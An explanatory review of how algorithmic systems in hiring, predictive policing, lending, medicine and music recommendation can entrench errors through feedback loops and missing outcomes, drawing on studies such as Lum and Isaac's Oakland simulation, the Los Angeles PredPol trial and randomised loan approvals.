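Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or didn't. The vendor stored the results and reused them if the person applied elsewhere within 330 days. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If every decision had been independent at that rate, about 1 in 6,000 people who applied to ten positions would have been rejected from all ten. In fact, 4% were. This comparison is rough because positions differ in how selective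 they are, but Bommasani and colleagues also found that the rate was higher than chance would produce. They calculated that applicants would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The pattern of rejections was close to what they would expect if employers had decided independently. The pymetrics results don't prove that the models were wrong about the people they kept rejecting, since several accurate models would also agree about a weak candidate. The researchers didn't test whether the games predict job performance. They found that at least one model would have recommended each applicant if that person had applied for every position.

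Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If three people compete for two jobs, one goes without work whether the firms use one ranking or two. With random rankings, each person's chance of missing out is one-third in both cases. This is a good answer for a labour market with a fixed number of vacancies, but it is weaker for credit, where a lender may approve everyone above a cut-off. An applicant whom all lenders underrate can then lose a loan without anyone else gaining one.

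But Hedden and Raghavan concede that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates over those about whom less is known, so it explores too little. Combining many different algorithms into one could solve the problem, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

Outside data can create a similar dependence even when the models differ. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found in tests on standard datasets that sharing training data reliably made the same individuals receive bad outcomes from different decision-makers. If every lender buys the same bureau's records, a gap in those records affects every lender.

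### Whether change comes in time

The sceptics' remaining argument is that old evidence loses its value as conditions change. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, study people who make the same choice one after another. Each person sees the earlier choices but not their outcomes, and has a private clue that is right with probability $\alpha$. If the first few people happen to agree, later people may all ignore their own clues and copy that choice. In an unchanging world, this copying can go on forever, even if the choice is wrong.

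Now suppose that after each decision there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that the better choice changes. People know this, so they trust the earlier choices less and less, and eventually somebody acts on a private clue again. For $\varepsilon$ below one-half, the copying can last for at most

$$K = \frac{\log\bigl(1-2\alpha(1-\alpha)\bigr)}{\log(1-2\varepsilon)}$$

decisions. If clues are right 70% of the time and the probability of a change is 1%, the limit is about 27 decisions. If it is 0.1%, the limit is about 270. When change is sufficiently unpredictable, with $\varepsilon$ between one-quarter and three-quarters, copying never starts.

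So outside information corrects errors most slowly where conditions are most stable. Moscarini and colleagues prove only that each spell of copying ends, and people may then start copying another wrong choice. Meanwhile, the lender with 1,000 applicants wrongly refuses 94 people with short histories each year, so an error that lasted ten years would deny 940 good applicants a loan.

In the model, everyone also receives new information regardless of what others have done, whereas a lender with a fixed cut-off receives none about the people it refuses. Forgetting old data isn't enough by itself to keep the distortion small, because in the urn model without reports it only made patrols move to one area faster.

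A provider could respond to a changing market by experimenting more, but a profit-maximising provider won't necessarily keep learning. Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, analyse a seller whose customers' demand switches at random between two patterns. The best policy is either to experiment a great deal and follow demand closely, or to experiment moderately and follow it poorly, depending on how heavily the seller discounts future profit and how often demand switches. In the second case, the seller eventually gets trapped in a limited range of choices. A small change in these conditions can make the best policy jump from one to the other.

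Change can also make a good model worse. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a model works only if new cases resemble those it learned from. They think this is plausible for credit card applicants from one day to the next, but if conditions are that stable, the lender's mistakes will also take a long time to show.

### What would decide the matter

A researcher could run the same patrol-planning software on a city's reported incidents alone, and then on those reports together with the incidents officers discover. If the recommended patrols barely differed over many rounds of retraining, the sceptics would be right that discoveries add little distortion. The researcher would still need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on people calling the police, such as a survey of victims, to find out whether the reports were misleading.

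A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, including some of every kind, and compare their repayments with its predictions. If outside data keep the distortion small, the predictions should be nearly right from the start or improve as the lender adds bureau records. If the loop matters more, the errors should persist for the kinds of people the lender normally never approves. Repeating the test over several years would show how quickly the predictions improve, if they do.

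To compare models with people, the lender would ask its loan officers to predict repayment for the same sample before anyone received a loan. To test shared hiring models, several employers would have to hire some applicants whom all the models had rejected and record how they performed. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the models agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake.

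## Whether the loop runs away in policing

In the urn model, patrols drift towards the area where the police already have the most records. For this to happen in a real city, officers have to go where the software sends them, find crimes they would otherwise have missed, and enter them in the data the software learns from. Simulations usually assume some of these steps. The few studies that use field data suggest that some steps are weak, and that patrols reduce the number of new records for certain crimes.

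### Drug patrols in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) asked what would have happened if police in Oakland, California, had used PredPol's published algorithm against drug crime. They first estimated the number of drug users in each square of a grid without using police data. To do this, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

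Police records from 2010 show drug arrests concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely poor and non-white areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Estimated drug use, by contrast, was fairly even and varied mainly with the number of people living in each square.

Lum and Isaac then gave the algorithm the police records of drug crime and had it predict the next day's riskiest squares throughout 2011. PredPol's founders had adapted it from models of earthquake aftershocks. As Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) give it in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, the predicted rate of crime in square $n$ at time $t$ is

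$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the square's background rate and the $t_i$ are the times of earlier recorded crimes there. Each one raises the predicted rate, and the effect fades at a speed set by $\omega$. If the background rate is one crime per 100 days, $\theta$ is 0.2 and $\omega$ is 0.1 per day, a recorded crime triples the predicted rate at first, from 0.01 to 0.03 a day. Ten days later the rate is still about 0.017.

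The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for drug patrols at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. The survey data suggested that all these groups used drugs at similar rates. This first experiment contained no feedback, because the predictions didn't change the records. It shows that uneven records lead to uneven patrols, which would also happen if a police chief used the same records to plan patrols by hand.

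To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed in every targeted square by 20% and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. Its estimates increasingly concentrated crime in the targeted squares. The 20% was an assumption, though a milder one than in the basic urn model, where an area without a patrol produces no records. If two squares have equal crime and the police always patrol the first, its recorded crime rate should end up about 20% higher than the second's, and the gap should then stop growing. But software that flags only the top-ranked squares could still send every patrol to the first square, so a modest error in the data can greatly distort where police patrol.

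### What PredPol was fed

PredPol replied that its product didn't work this way. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites the company's statement that it used no data on drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company as saying it left out drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. PredPol therefore accepted much of the argument about drug data and denied only that it applied to its product.

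Lum answered this and other criticisms in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The Oakland data included drug incidents that hadn't led to an arrest. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on the police records. She argued that any crime data will vary with police attention and with residents' willingness to report. Critics also objected that the survey-based estimate places drug use at people's homes, although they don't always take drugs there. Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors.

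These are good reasons to distrust police records in general, but they don't show that a loop would be as strong for burglary as for drugs. The loop's strength depends on how many crimes the police discover themselves. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers at the scene report about 6%. If 6% of records depend on patrols, the urn model behaves roughly as it did when residents' reports had a 90% weight and patrols ended up within about one percentage point of the correct split. A runaway loop therefore looks unlikely for crimes that victims report, if victims in different areas report at similar rates.

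### Uneven reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when victims' reporting rates differ between districts. Few cities publish these rates, so they used a chamber of commerce survey of about 10,000 residents across the 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia. The share of residents who had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 ranged from 5% to 18% across districts, and the share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

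The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched these figures, then deleted the crimes that victims wouldn't have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of this data. Each day for 189 days, it picked the 50 squares with the highest predicted crime, which covered about 6% of the city. They repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

When the model learned from every crime, it placed about the right number of hot spots in each district. When it learned only from reported crimes, it placed, on average, 20% of the correct number in Usaquén, which had the city's highest share of victims and lowest reporting rate. It placed 126% of the correct number in Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. A much simpler model, based on moving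 averages of past crime, made similar errors.

Nobody patrolled this simulated city, so there was no feedback. Removing officers' discoveries from the data would stop the loop in the urn model, but it would not have helped Usaquén. The crimes were simulated, but the differences in reporting came from a real survey, so the simulation is better evidence of a problem than an invented example would be.

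Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each square's predicted crime by its district's reporting rate. In Usaquén, this makes every report count almost eight times. The correction brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but often picked the wrong squares within them. If two squares in Usaquén have equal crime and by chance only one produces a report, the correction multiplies the difference between them by almost eight. Police would need a reporting rate for each square, which would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

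Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes software that compares an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas and flags areas that differ. According to the paper, such a difference is not an estimate of unreported crime. A police force could use it to choose where to run a survey, but not to decide how many patrols to send.

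### The trial in Los Angeles

Brantingham and colleagues used data from a randomised trial that the Los Angeles police ran in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in a division received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and instructions to patrol them in their spare time. The map came at random from either the algorithm or one of the division's crime analysts, and officers didn't know which. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

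The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions ($p = 0.70$) or inside the boxes ($p = 0.40$). Total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Inside the boxes, officers made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days as on analyst days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm picking places with more crime, so they compared arrests with the number of crimes reported there.

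| Division | Days with analyst's map | Days with algorithm's map | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 62 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 82 | 70 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 117 | 117 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the Foothill difference was statistically significant. However, the ratio could look normal even if there were a loop. If officers recorded more offences because they spent more time in a box, arrests and recorded crimes would rise together.

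The trial is valuable because officers used the maps on actual patrols, but it only compares the algorithm with the analysts. If the analysts already sent too many patrols to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and the algorithm did the same, the trial would show no difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, or whether stops and searches increased without leading to arrests.

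The trial was also badly suited to detecting a loop, though that wasn't its purpose. Officers switched between the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps from day to day, and everything they recorded went into the same police database. If patrols on algorithm days had distorted the records, both the algorithm and the analysts would have used the distorted records afterwards, so comparing the two kinds of day could not have revealed the problem.

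Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were directors, as their paper discloses. However, according to the technology news organisation The Markup (2021), another 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have directed two to four times as much patrol to Latino residents as to white residents. For Black residents, the estimate was 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as for white residents. The researchers found a way to narrow the gap with some loss of accuracy. PredPol's chief executive said the company didn't adopt it because it would reduce protection for neighbourhoods with the most victims.

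### Where PredPol sent patrols, and whether officers went

The Markup and Gizmodo found millions of PredPol's predictions on an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. In 20 of the 38, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. In 27 places, a disproportionate share of low-income households lived in the most targeted areas.

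These are the product's actual predictions, so PredPol's complaint about drug data doesn't apply. But they don't prove that a loop caused the pattern, because the targeted areas may have had more crime, or victims who were more likely to report it. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites a 2012 government report that found Black, Latino and poorer Americans were more likely than others to report crimes against them. Those extra reports could bring patrols to their neighbourhoods even if officers never discovered a crime themselves.

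Officers also may not have acted on the predictions. In arrest records that eleven police departments gave The Markup, arrest rates in targeted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. Only the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, provided more than a few days of records on officers' visits. They had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations in 2018, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. If nobody acted on PredPol's predictions in Plainfield, they could hardly have distorted the city's crime data.

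The Markup used the same records to check the software's accuracy. Fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions matched a crime of the predicted type later reported during the shift, a success rate below 0.5%. For burglary, the rate was 0.1%. A low rate was to be expected, since the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day. An officer sent to one of these boxes would almost never have found the predicted crime, though the low rate doesn't show that the software did worse than chance.

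The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) explains why the test left out the boxes that officers had visited. If an officer goes to a box and no crime occurs, either the prediction was wrong or the officer's presence prevented the crime. A police force that followed every prediction would therefore have no simple way to check any of them, much as a lender can't check whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

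### When patrols reduce crime

The Oakland simulation and the urn model both assume that more patrols lead to more recorded crime. But police forces buy this software to prevent crime, and if it works, patrols should reduce the number of new records. Akpinar and colleagues describe an experiment in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so arrests can't have added many crimes to the records. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no reduction in crime.

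Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) provides the closest field evidence on the loop. It studies an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol marked the 24 riskiest boxes in each district for every shift. PredPol used calls about gunfire and records of assault, robbery, car theft and theft from cars. In November 2019 the police added home and commercial burglary to the list, which moved some of the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes officers had been told to patrol with similar boxes they were no longer shown.

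| Records per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect of sending the box to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| Calls about gunfire | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 (weak evidence) |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, with no sign that it had moved to neighbouring boxes. A drop like this would tend to make the loop correct itself. If patrols reduce a box's crimes from 10 to 7, the software learns from the 7 and may stop sending officers there. Crime may then return to 10, which puts the box back on the list. The records are still misleading, because they make the box look safer than it would be without patrols, but the patrols don't become more and more concentrated in one place.

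Gunfire calls rose, so a system that learned only from them might reinforce itself. PredPol didn't use traffic incidents in this jurisdiction, but they show what could happen with offences that an officer must be there to notice. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software uses. This supports both Lum and Isaac's concern about drug data and PredPol's decision to leave it out.

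Crime fell, but Black and white people were not treated equally. In and around the boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people ($p = 0.019$ for the difference). Weaker evidence suggests that officers also arrested more Black people in traffic incidents. So predictive policing could widen racial gaps in arrests without a runaway loop. These results come from a draft paper about one jurisdiction, and Jabri had no direct record of where officers went.

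### The Baltimore simulation

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol with the older practice of hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recent crime is densest. It represents hot-spot policing with a standard method that turns each recorded crime into a small smooth hill on the map and adds the hills together. One version uses a month of records and the other a year or more.

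The simulation ran for 300 days from the start of 2019, using real crime records from Baltimore. Each morning the system assigned officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer then had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood, so the chance that $k$ officers would detect it was

$$1 - 0.5^k$$

One officer detected half the crimes in a neighbourhood, five detected 97%, and a neighbourhood with no officers had no detections. The researchers added the detected crimes to the next day's data. They ran eight settings 20 times each, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and the chance that residents would report each crime (zero or 40%).

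They measured bias in two ways. The first was the gap between Black and white neighbourhoods, both in their average share of officers and in their share of officers relative to their share of crime. The second was inequality among all neighbourhoods in the same two quantities, measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every neighbourhood has the same value and approaches 1 when one neighbourhood has everything. They counted bias as amplified when a line fitted to a measure sloped upwards over the 300 days.

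| Settings, out of 8, in which bias grew | PredPol | Hot spots, one month | Hot spots, a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality among neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's bias grew in more settings, and usually faster, but it started from a lower level. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate system in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in five or six, depending on the measure. By the last day, hot-spot policing with the longer history was the most accurate in six. A city that compared the systems for a few months might therefore choose differently from one that compared them for several years.

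The direction of the bias depended on which crimes PredPol used as data. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. The second result is the opposite of what Lum and Isaac's work on Oakland would suggest.

Bias also didn't grow steadily as it does in the urn model. When the pattern of recorded crime changed, for example with the season, officers followed it and a racial gap could shrink for a time. Some of these improvements may be misleading, because Semsar and colleagues measured the size of the gap but not its direction. Suppose Black neighbourhoods start with an average share of officers 2 points higher than white ones, and after 300 days white neighbourhoods are 1 point ahead. The gap falls from 2 to 0 and then rises to 1, so the fitted line slopes down and counts as an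 improvement, even though patrols moved in the same direction throughout. The researchers found that this happened in every setting where the racial gap appeared to narrow.

The simulation probably exaggerates the loop, since real officers detect far fewer than half of the crimes around them. It also assumes that patrols don't deter crime, that residents of every neighbourhood report at the same rate, and that the police database contains every crime. The feedback was on in all eight settings, so some of the trends may come from ordinary changes in where crime occurred. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Chapman and others that was run both with and without feedback. With crimes scattered at random, hot spots appeared after 48 days with feedback but not without it. Semsar and colleagues point out that only ten areas could receive police in that simulation, which may have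 caused some of the concentration.

### The missing field study

None of these studies follows a real police force long enough to see whether its own patrols distort its later predictions. The Los Angeles trial switched methods too often, Jabri measured the effect of patrols on crime but not on later predictions, and The Markup had almost no records of where officers went.

A better study would randomly assign whole districts to software that learns from all police records, to software that leaves out crimes officers discover themselves, or to their old patrols. The assignments would last at least a year. Each district's software would learn only from that district's records, and the police would log officers' movements. If patrols in the first two groups diverged while victim surveys showed no matching change in crime, that would be good evidence of a loop.

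### Current use and the law

Several American cities dropped these tools before anyone ran such a study. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in June 2020, and Oakland banned it in January 2021. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. A larger company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers. SoundThinking told The Markup that it hadn't bought the crime-prediction code, but it had acquired HunchLab, another predictive policing company, in 2018.

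Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban concerns individuals, so it generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will occur, such as PredPol's. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics consider the police exemptions so wide that much of what the Act seems to forbid could continue.

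Britain has no equivalent law. Jorgensen and colleagues describe strong political pressure on its police to adopt AI on a large scale, under mostly voluntary guidance. Under a national playbook, forces should consider which groups a tool might affect differently, but it contains little guidance on how to test for this, and forces rarely publish such tests. It is also hard to find out which forces use predictive tools because police forces, unlike central government departments, don't have to publish records of the algorithms they use. By 2025 the public register contained only two police records.

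Jorgensen and colleagues asked 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics, working in small groups, to judge 13 uses of AI in policing. All three groups that rated the mapping of crime hot spots called it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific settings and with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated software for predicting whether individuals will offend said the police should not use it. They objected to making such predictions at all, so better data would not have changed their minds. Most participants already worked on racial bias in policing, so their views may not match those of the public or of other officers.

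## What was found when the missing cases were observed

In lending, medicine, music and city repairs, researchers have occasionally been able to observe what a system left out and compare it with the partial data. Nobody has yet run the long field study that could settle the argument about policing.

### A lender that approved almost everyone

Many studies of reject inference test their methods only on applicants whom a lender approved, so they can't show whether the methods work for rejected applicants. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) used data from a British lender that occasionally accepted almost every applicant, and absorbed the losses, to learn how they would all repay. The lender would normally have refused about a third of the 12,208 applicants, and the data identified which ones.

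A model trained only on the applicants this lender would normally have accepted predicted repayment among all applicants just as well as a model trained on everyone, so nothing needed correcting. This was probably because the lender's usual standards were loose. Almost 30% of the people it would normally have accepted went into debt recovery within 12 months, so the accepted group already contained plenty of bad risks for a model to learn from.

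Banasik and Crook simulated a stricter lender. They built an acceptance score from the 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales, and divided these into five equal bands. The repayment rate was 89% in the best band and 45% in the worst. They then trained a model on the best band alone, as if the lender had refused everyone else, and tested it on 3,222 other applicants from all five bands.

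The model classified 70.2% of these applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for a model trained on every band. Approving everyone would have been right 66.6% of the time, so without the missing cases the strict lender lost about half of the accuracy a model could add. The lender would not have seen the problem in its own records, because the same model was right 89.3% of the time on applicants from the best band.

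Most of the loss came from the model's cut-off, which suited a group in which 89% repay. The model still ranked applicants fairly well. When Banasik and Crook moved the cut-off to match the true share of good payers, accuracy rose to 72.6%, recovering 2.4 of the 3.5 percentage points lost. A lender could estimate that share with a small lottery, even one too small to show which kinds of people repay.

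Reject inference did not help. Weighting accepted applicants by their inverse chance of acceptance reduced accuracy to 69.2%. A version of Heckman's correction for yes-or-no outcomes scored 69.8%, against 70.1% for the same kind of model without the correction. Combining the two methods gave 56.8%, worse than approving everyone.

The weighting failed because few accepted applicants resembled the refused ones. At the bottom of the acceptance ranking, 37 accepted applicants represented 4,604 refused ones, or about 125 each. Of these 37, 31 repaid (84%), compared with 61% of all the refused applicants. Heckman's correction had little to correct, because the unrecorded influences on acceptance and repayment were almost uncorrelated. This was to be expected, because the researchers had calculated the acceptance score from the applicants' files. The correction might help more at a lender whose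 staff often overrule the scorecard.

### Loans approved at random

Kreditech, a lender later called Monedo, allowed a harder test by approving some small loans in Spain at random. Kozodoi and colleagues had repayment records for 1,967 such loans. In this random sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those the lender had accepted in the usual way. The lender had historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants, so these figures imply that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted.

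Kozodoi and colleagues trained models that treated the refused applicants in different ways, then tested each model on the random sample. The last column gives the default rate among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants | Ranking score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
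| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman's correction for yes-or-no outcomes | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Heckman's two steps, with a machine learning model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Weighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The established methods either changed the model very little or made it worse. Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter harmed it most, although the label would have been right for about three-quarters of them.

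The researchers' own method first discards the refused applicants who least resemble the accepted ones, because guesses about them are unreliable. It also discards those who resemble them most, because they add little information. A simple model then labels some of the rest, choosing those with the most extreme predictions and adding more defaulters than repayers. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats until it stops helping. The discarding step contributed most of the improvement.

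Lending with this method would have led to about 22 defaults per 100 loans, compared with 24 under the uncorrected model. That improvement is useful, but in simulations where the researchers knew every outcome, the method undid only about 25% of the damage caused by the missing outcomes. They conclude that reject inference has only modest potential to improve credit models.

Kozodoi and colleagues had more success in estimating how well an existing model would perform. When they judged a model's ranking score on accepted borrowers alone, their estimate was typically off by 0.12, a large error on this scale. Their alternative uses an existing score to give each refused applicant a rough probability of default, draws random outcomes from these probabilities many times, and averages the results. This reduced the error to 0.01. They calculate that using this method to decide how many applicants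 to accept could raise a lender's profit by about 8%.

### Heart-attack tests that doctors did not order

An emergency doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist looks for a blockage from inside the arteries. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a test in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the patients tested went on to have a stent or heart surgery.

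Testing seemed worthwhile on average, at \$89,714 for each year of life saved, well below a common limit of \$150,000. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on 16,405 facts about each patient and sorted the tested patients by predicted risk. Testing cost \$1.35 million per year of life saved in the lowest-risk fifth and \$46,017 in the highest-risk fifth. About 62% of the tests exceeded the limit. The hospital already had all these outcomes, but the waste was hard to see when they were averaged together.

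If the model's predictions had been correct for all the untested patients it rated high-risk, testing them would have revealed 2,738 more blockages, in a sample where doctors had found 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. Doctors had seen information that was missing from the model's data, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. Where ECGs were available, adding them to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients, including all the highest-risk untested patients.

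An analyst who estimated the missing results from the recorded facts would have greatly overestimated the doctors' mistakes. In New York's bail courts, by contrast, the unrecorded facts seemed to make judges' decisions worse.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked instead at what later happened to the untested patients. An untreated blockage often leads to a diagnosed heart attack, a dangerous heart rhythm or death within weeks. These events can be detected without an earlier test, although the hospital's records miss non-fatal events treated elsewhere. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event within 30 days exceeds 2%. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%, so most of them didn't need a test. The rate was 15.6% in the model's highest-risk group and 6.8% in the next group. Together these two groups made up just under 1% of the untested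 patients.

Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a serious event within 30 days. Frailty probably doesn't explain why these patients went untested. Doctors who had noticed the danger but thought a patient too frail for treatment should still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing shifts when staff tested more patients with shifts when they tested fewer. The patients who arrived were otherwise similar. More testing had no detectable effect on health overall. Among the highest-risk patients, however, those who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least, a reduction of roughly a third. This method resembles the comparison of strict and lenient judges, but has the advantage that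 deaths were recorded for both tested and untested patients.

The number of missed patients remains uncertain. Depending on the assumptions, the number of additional patients doctors should have tested was between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number they did test. Comparing shifts also provides no evidence about patients who would have gone untested on every shift.

A hospital that trained a model only on its own test results would learn mainly about the patients doctors suspect of being ill. The model that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

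### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The medical algorithm that recommended extra care for too few Black patients had a recorded outcome for every patient, but that outcome was the cost of care instead of the need for it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that health systems used the algorithm's scores to choose patients for programmes with limited places.

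Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees her doctor often and costs \$10,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs \$6,000. A perfectly accurate forecast of spending will rank the first patient above the second.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the risk scores with direct signs of illness. They used data on 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

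Simple checks could have missed the problem. Only 12% of the patients in the sample were Black, so giving Black patients 17.7% of the places might have looked generous. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the algorithm also predicted costs equally well for both groups, so testing it against its own label, cost, would have revealed nothing wrong.

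That paper presents a method for detecting distorted labels and applies it to total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. Finding the mistake took little data once someone had recorded a better measure of illness, but the method couldn't have helped a health system that kept only bills.

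Records of illness can also reveal the patients a system has missed. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have noticed the overall pattern.

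### Songs that listeners did not choose

Listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, could rate each song from one to five as it played. Recommendation systems learn people's tastes from ratings like these. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 experiment in which listeners rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. The experiment had 35,786 participants, and most of the analysis covers 5,400 who already had at least ten ratings on record.

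The random songs received far fewer fours and fives than the songs people had chosen to rate. The difference came from which songs they had rated, not from harsher scoring in the experiment. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both by choice and in the experiment, and the two scores mostly agreed. About 94% said they would very often rate a song they loved, compared with 37% for a song they felt neutral about. Listeners could also influence which songs their station played, so the songs they heard already leaned towards their tastes.

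The random ratings made it possible to estimate how likely people were to rate a song, depending on what they thought of it. For a song that deserves $v$ stars from a given listener, the probability is

$$\mu_v = \frac{\delta_v}{\beta_v}$$

The term $\delta_v$ is the share of all listener and song pairs for which the listener chose to give a rating of $v$. The term $\beta_v$ is the share for which the listener would give $v$ if asked, estimated from ratings of randomly chosen songs. Dividing $\delta_v$ by $\beta_v$ gives the probability that a listener chooses to rate a song she would give $v$. This was 22.5% for five-star songs and 1.1% for two-star songs. If a listener has given five stars to 10 of the 1,000 songs and two stars to another 10, these probabilities suggest that she would give five stars to about 44 songs and two stars to about 900.

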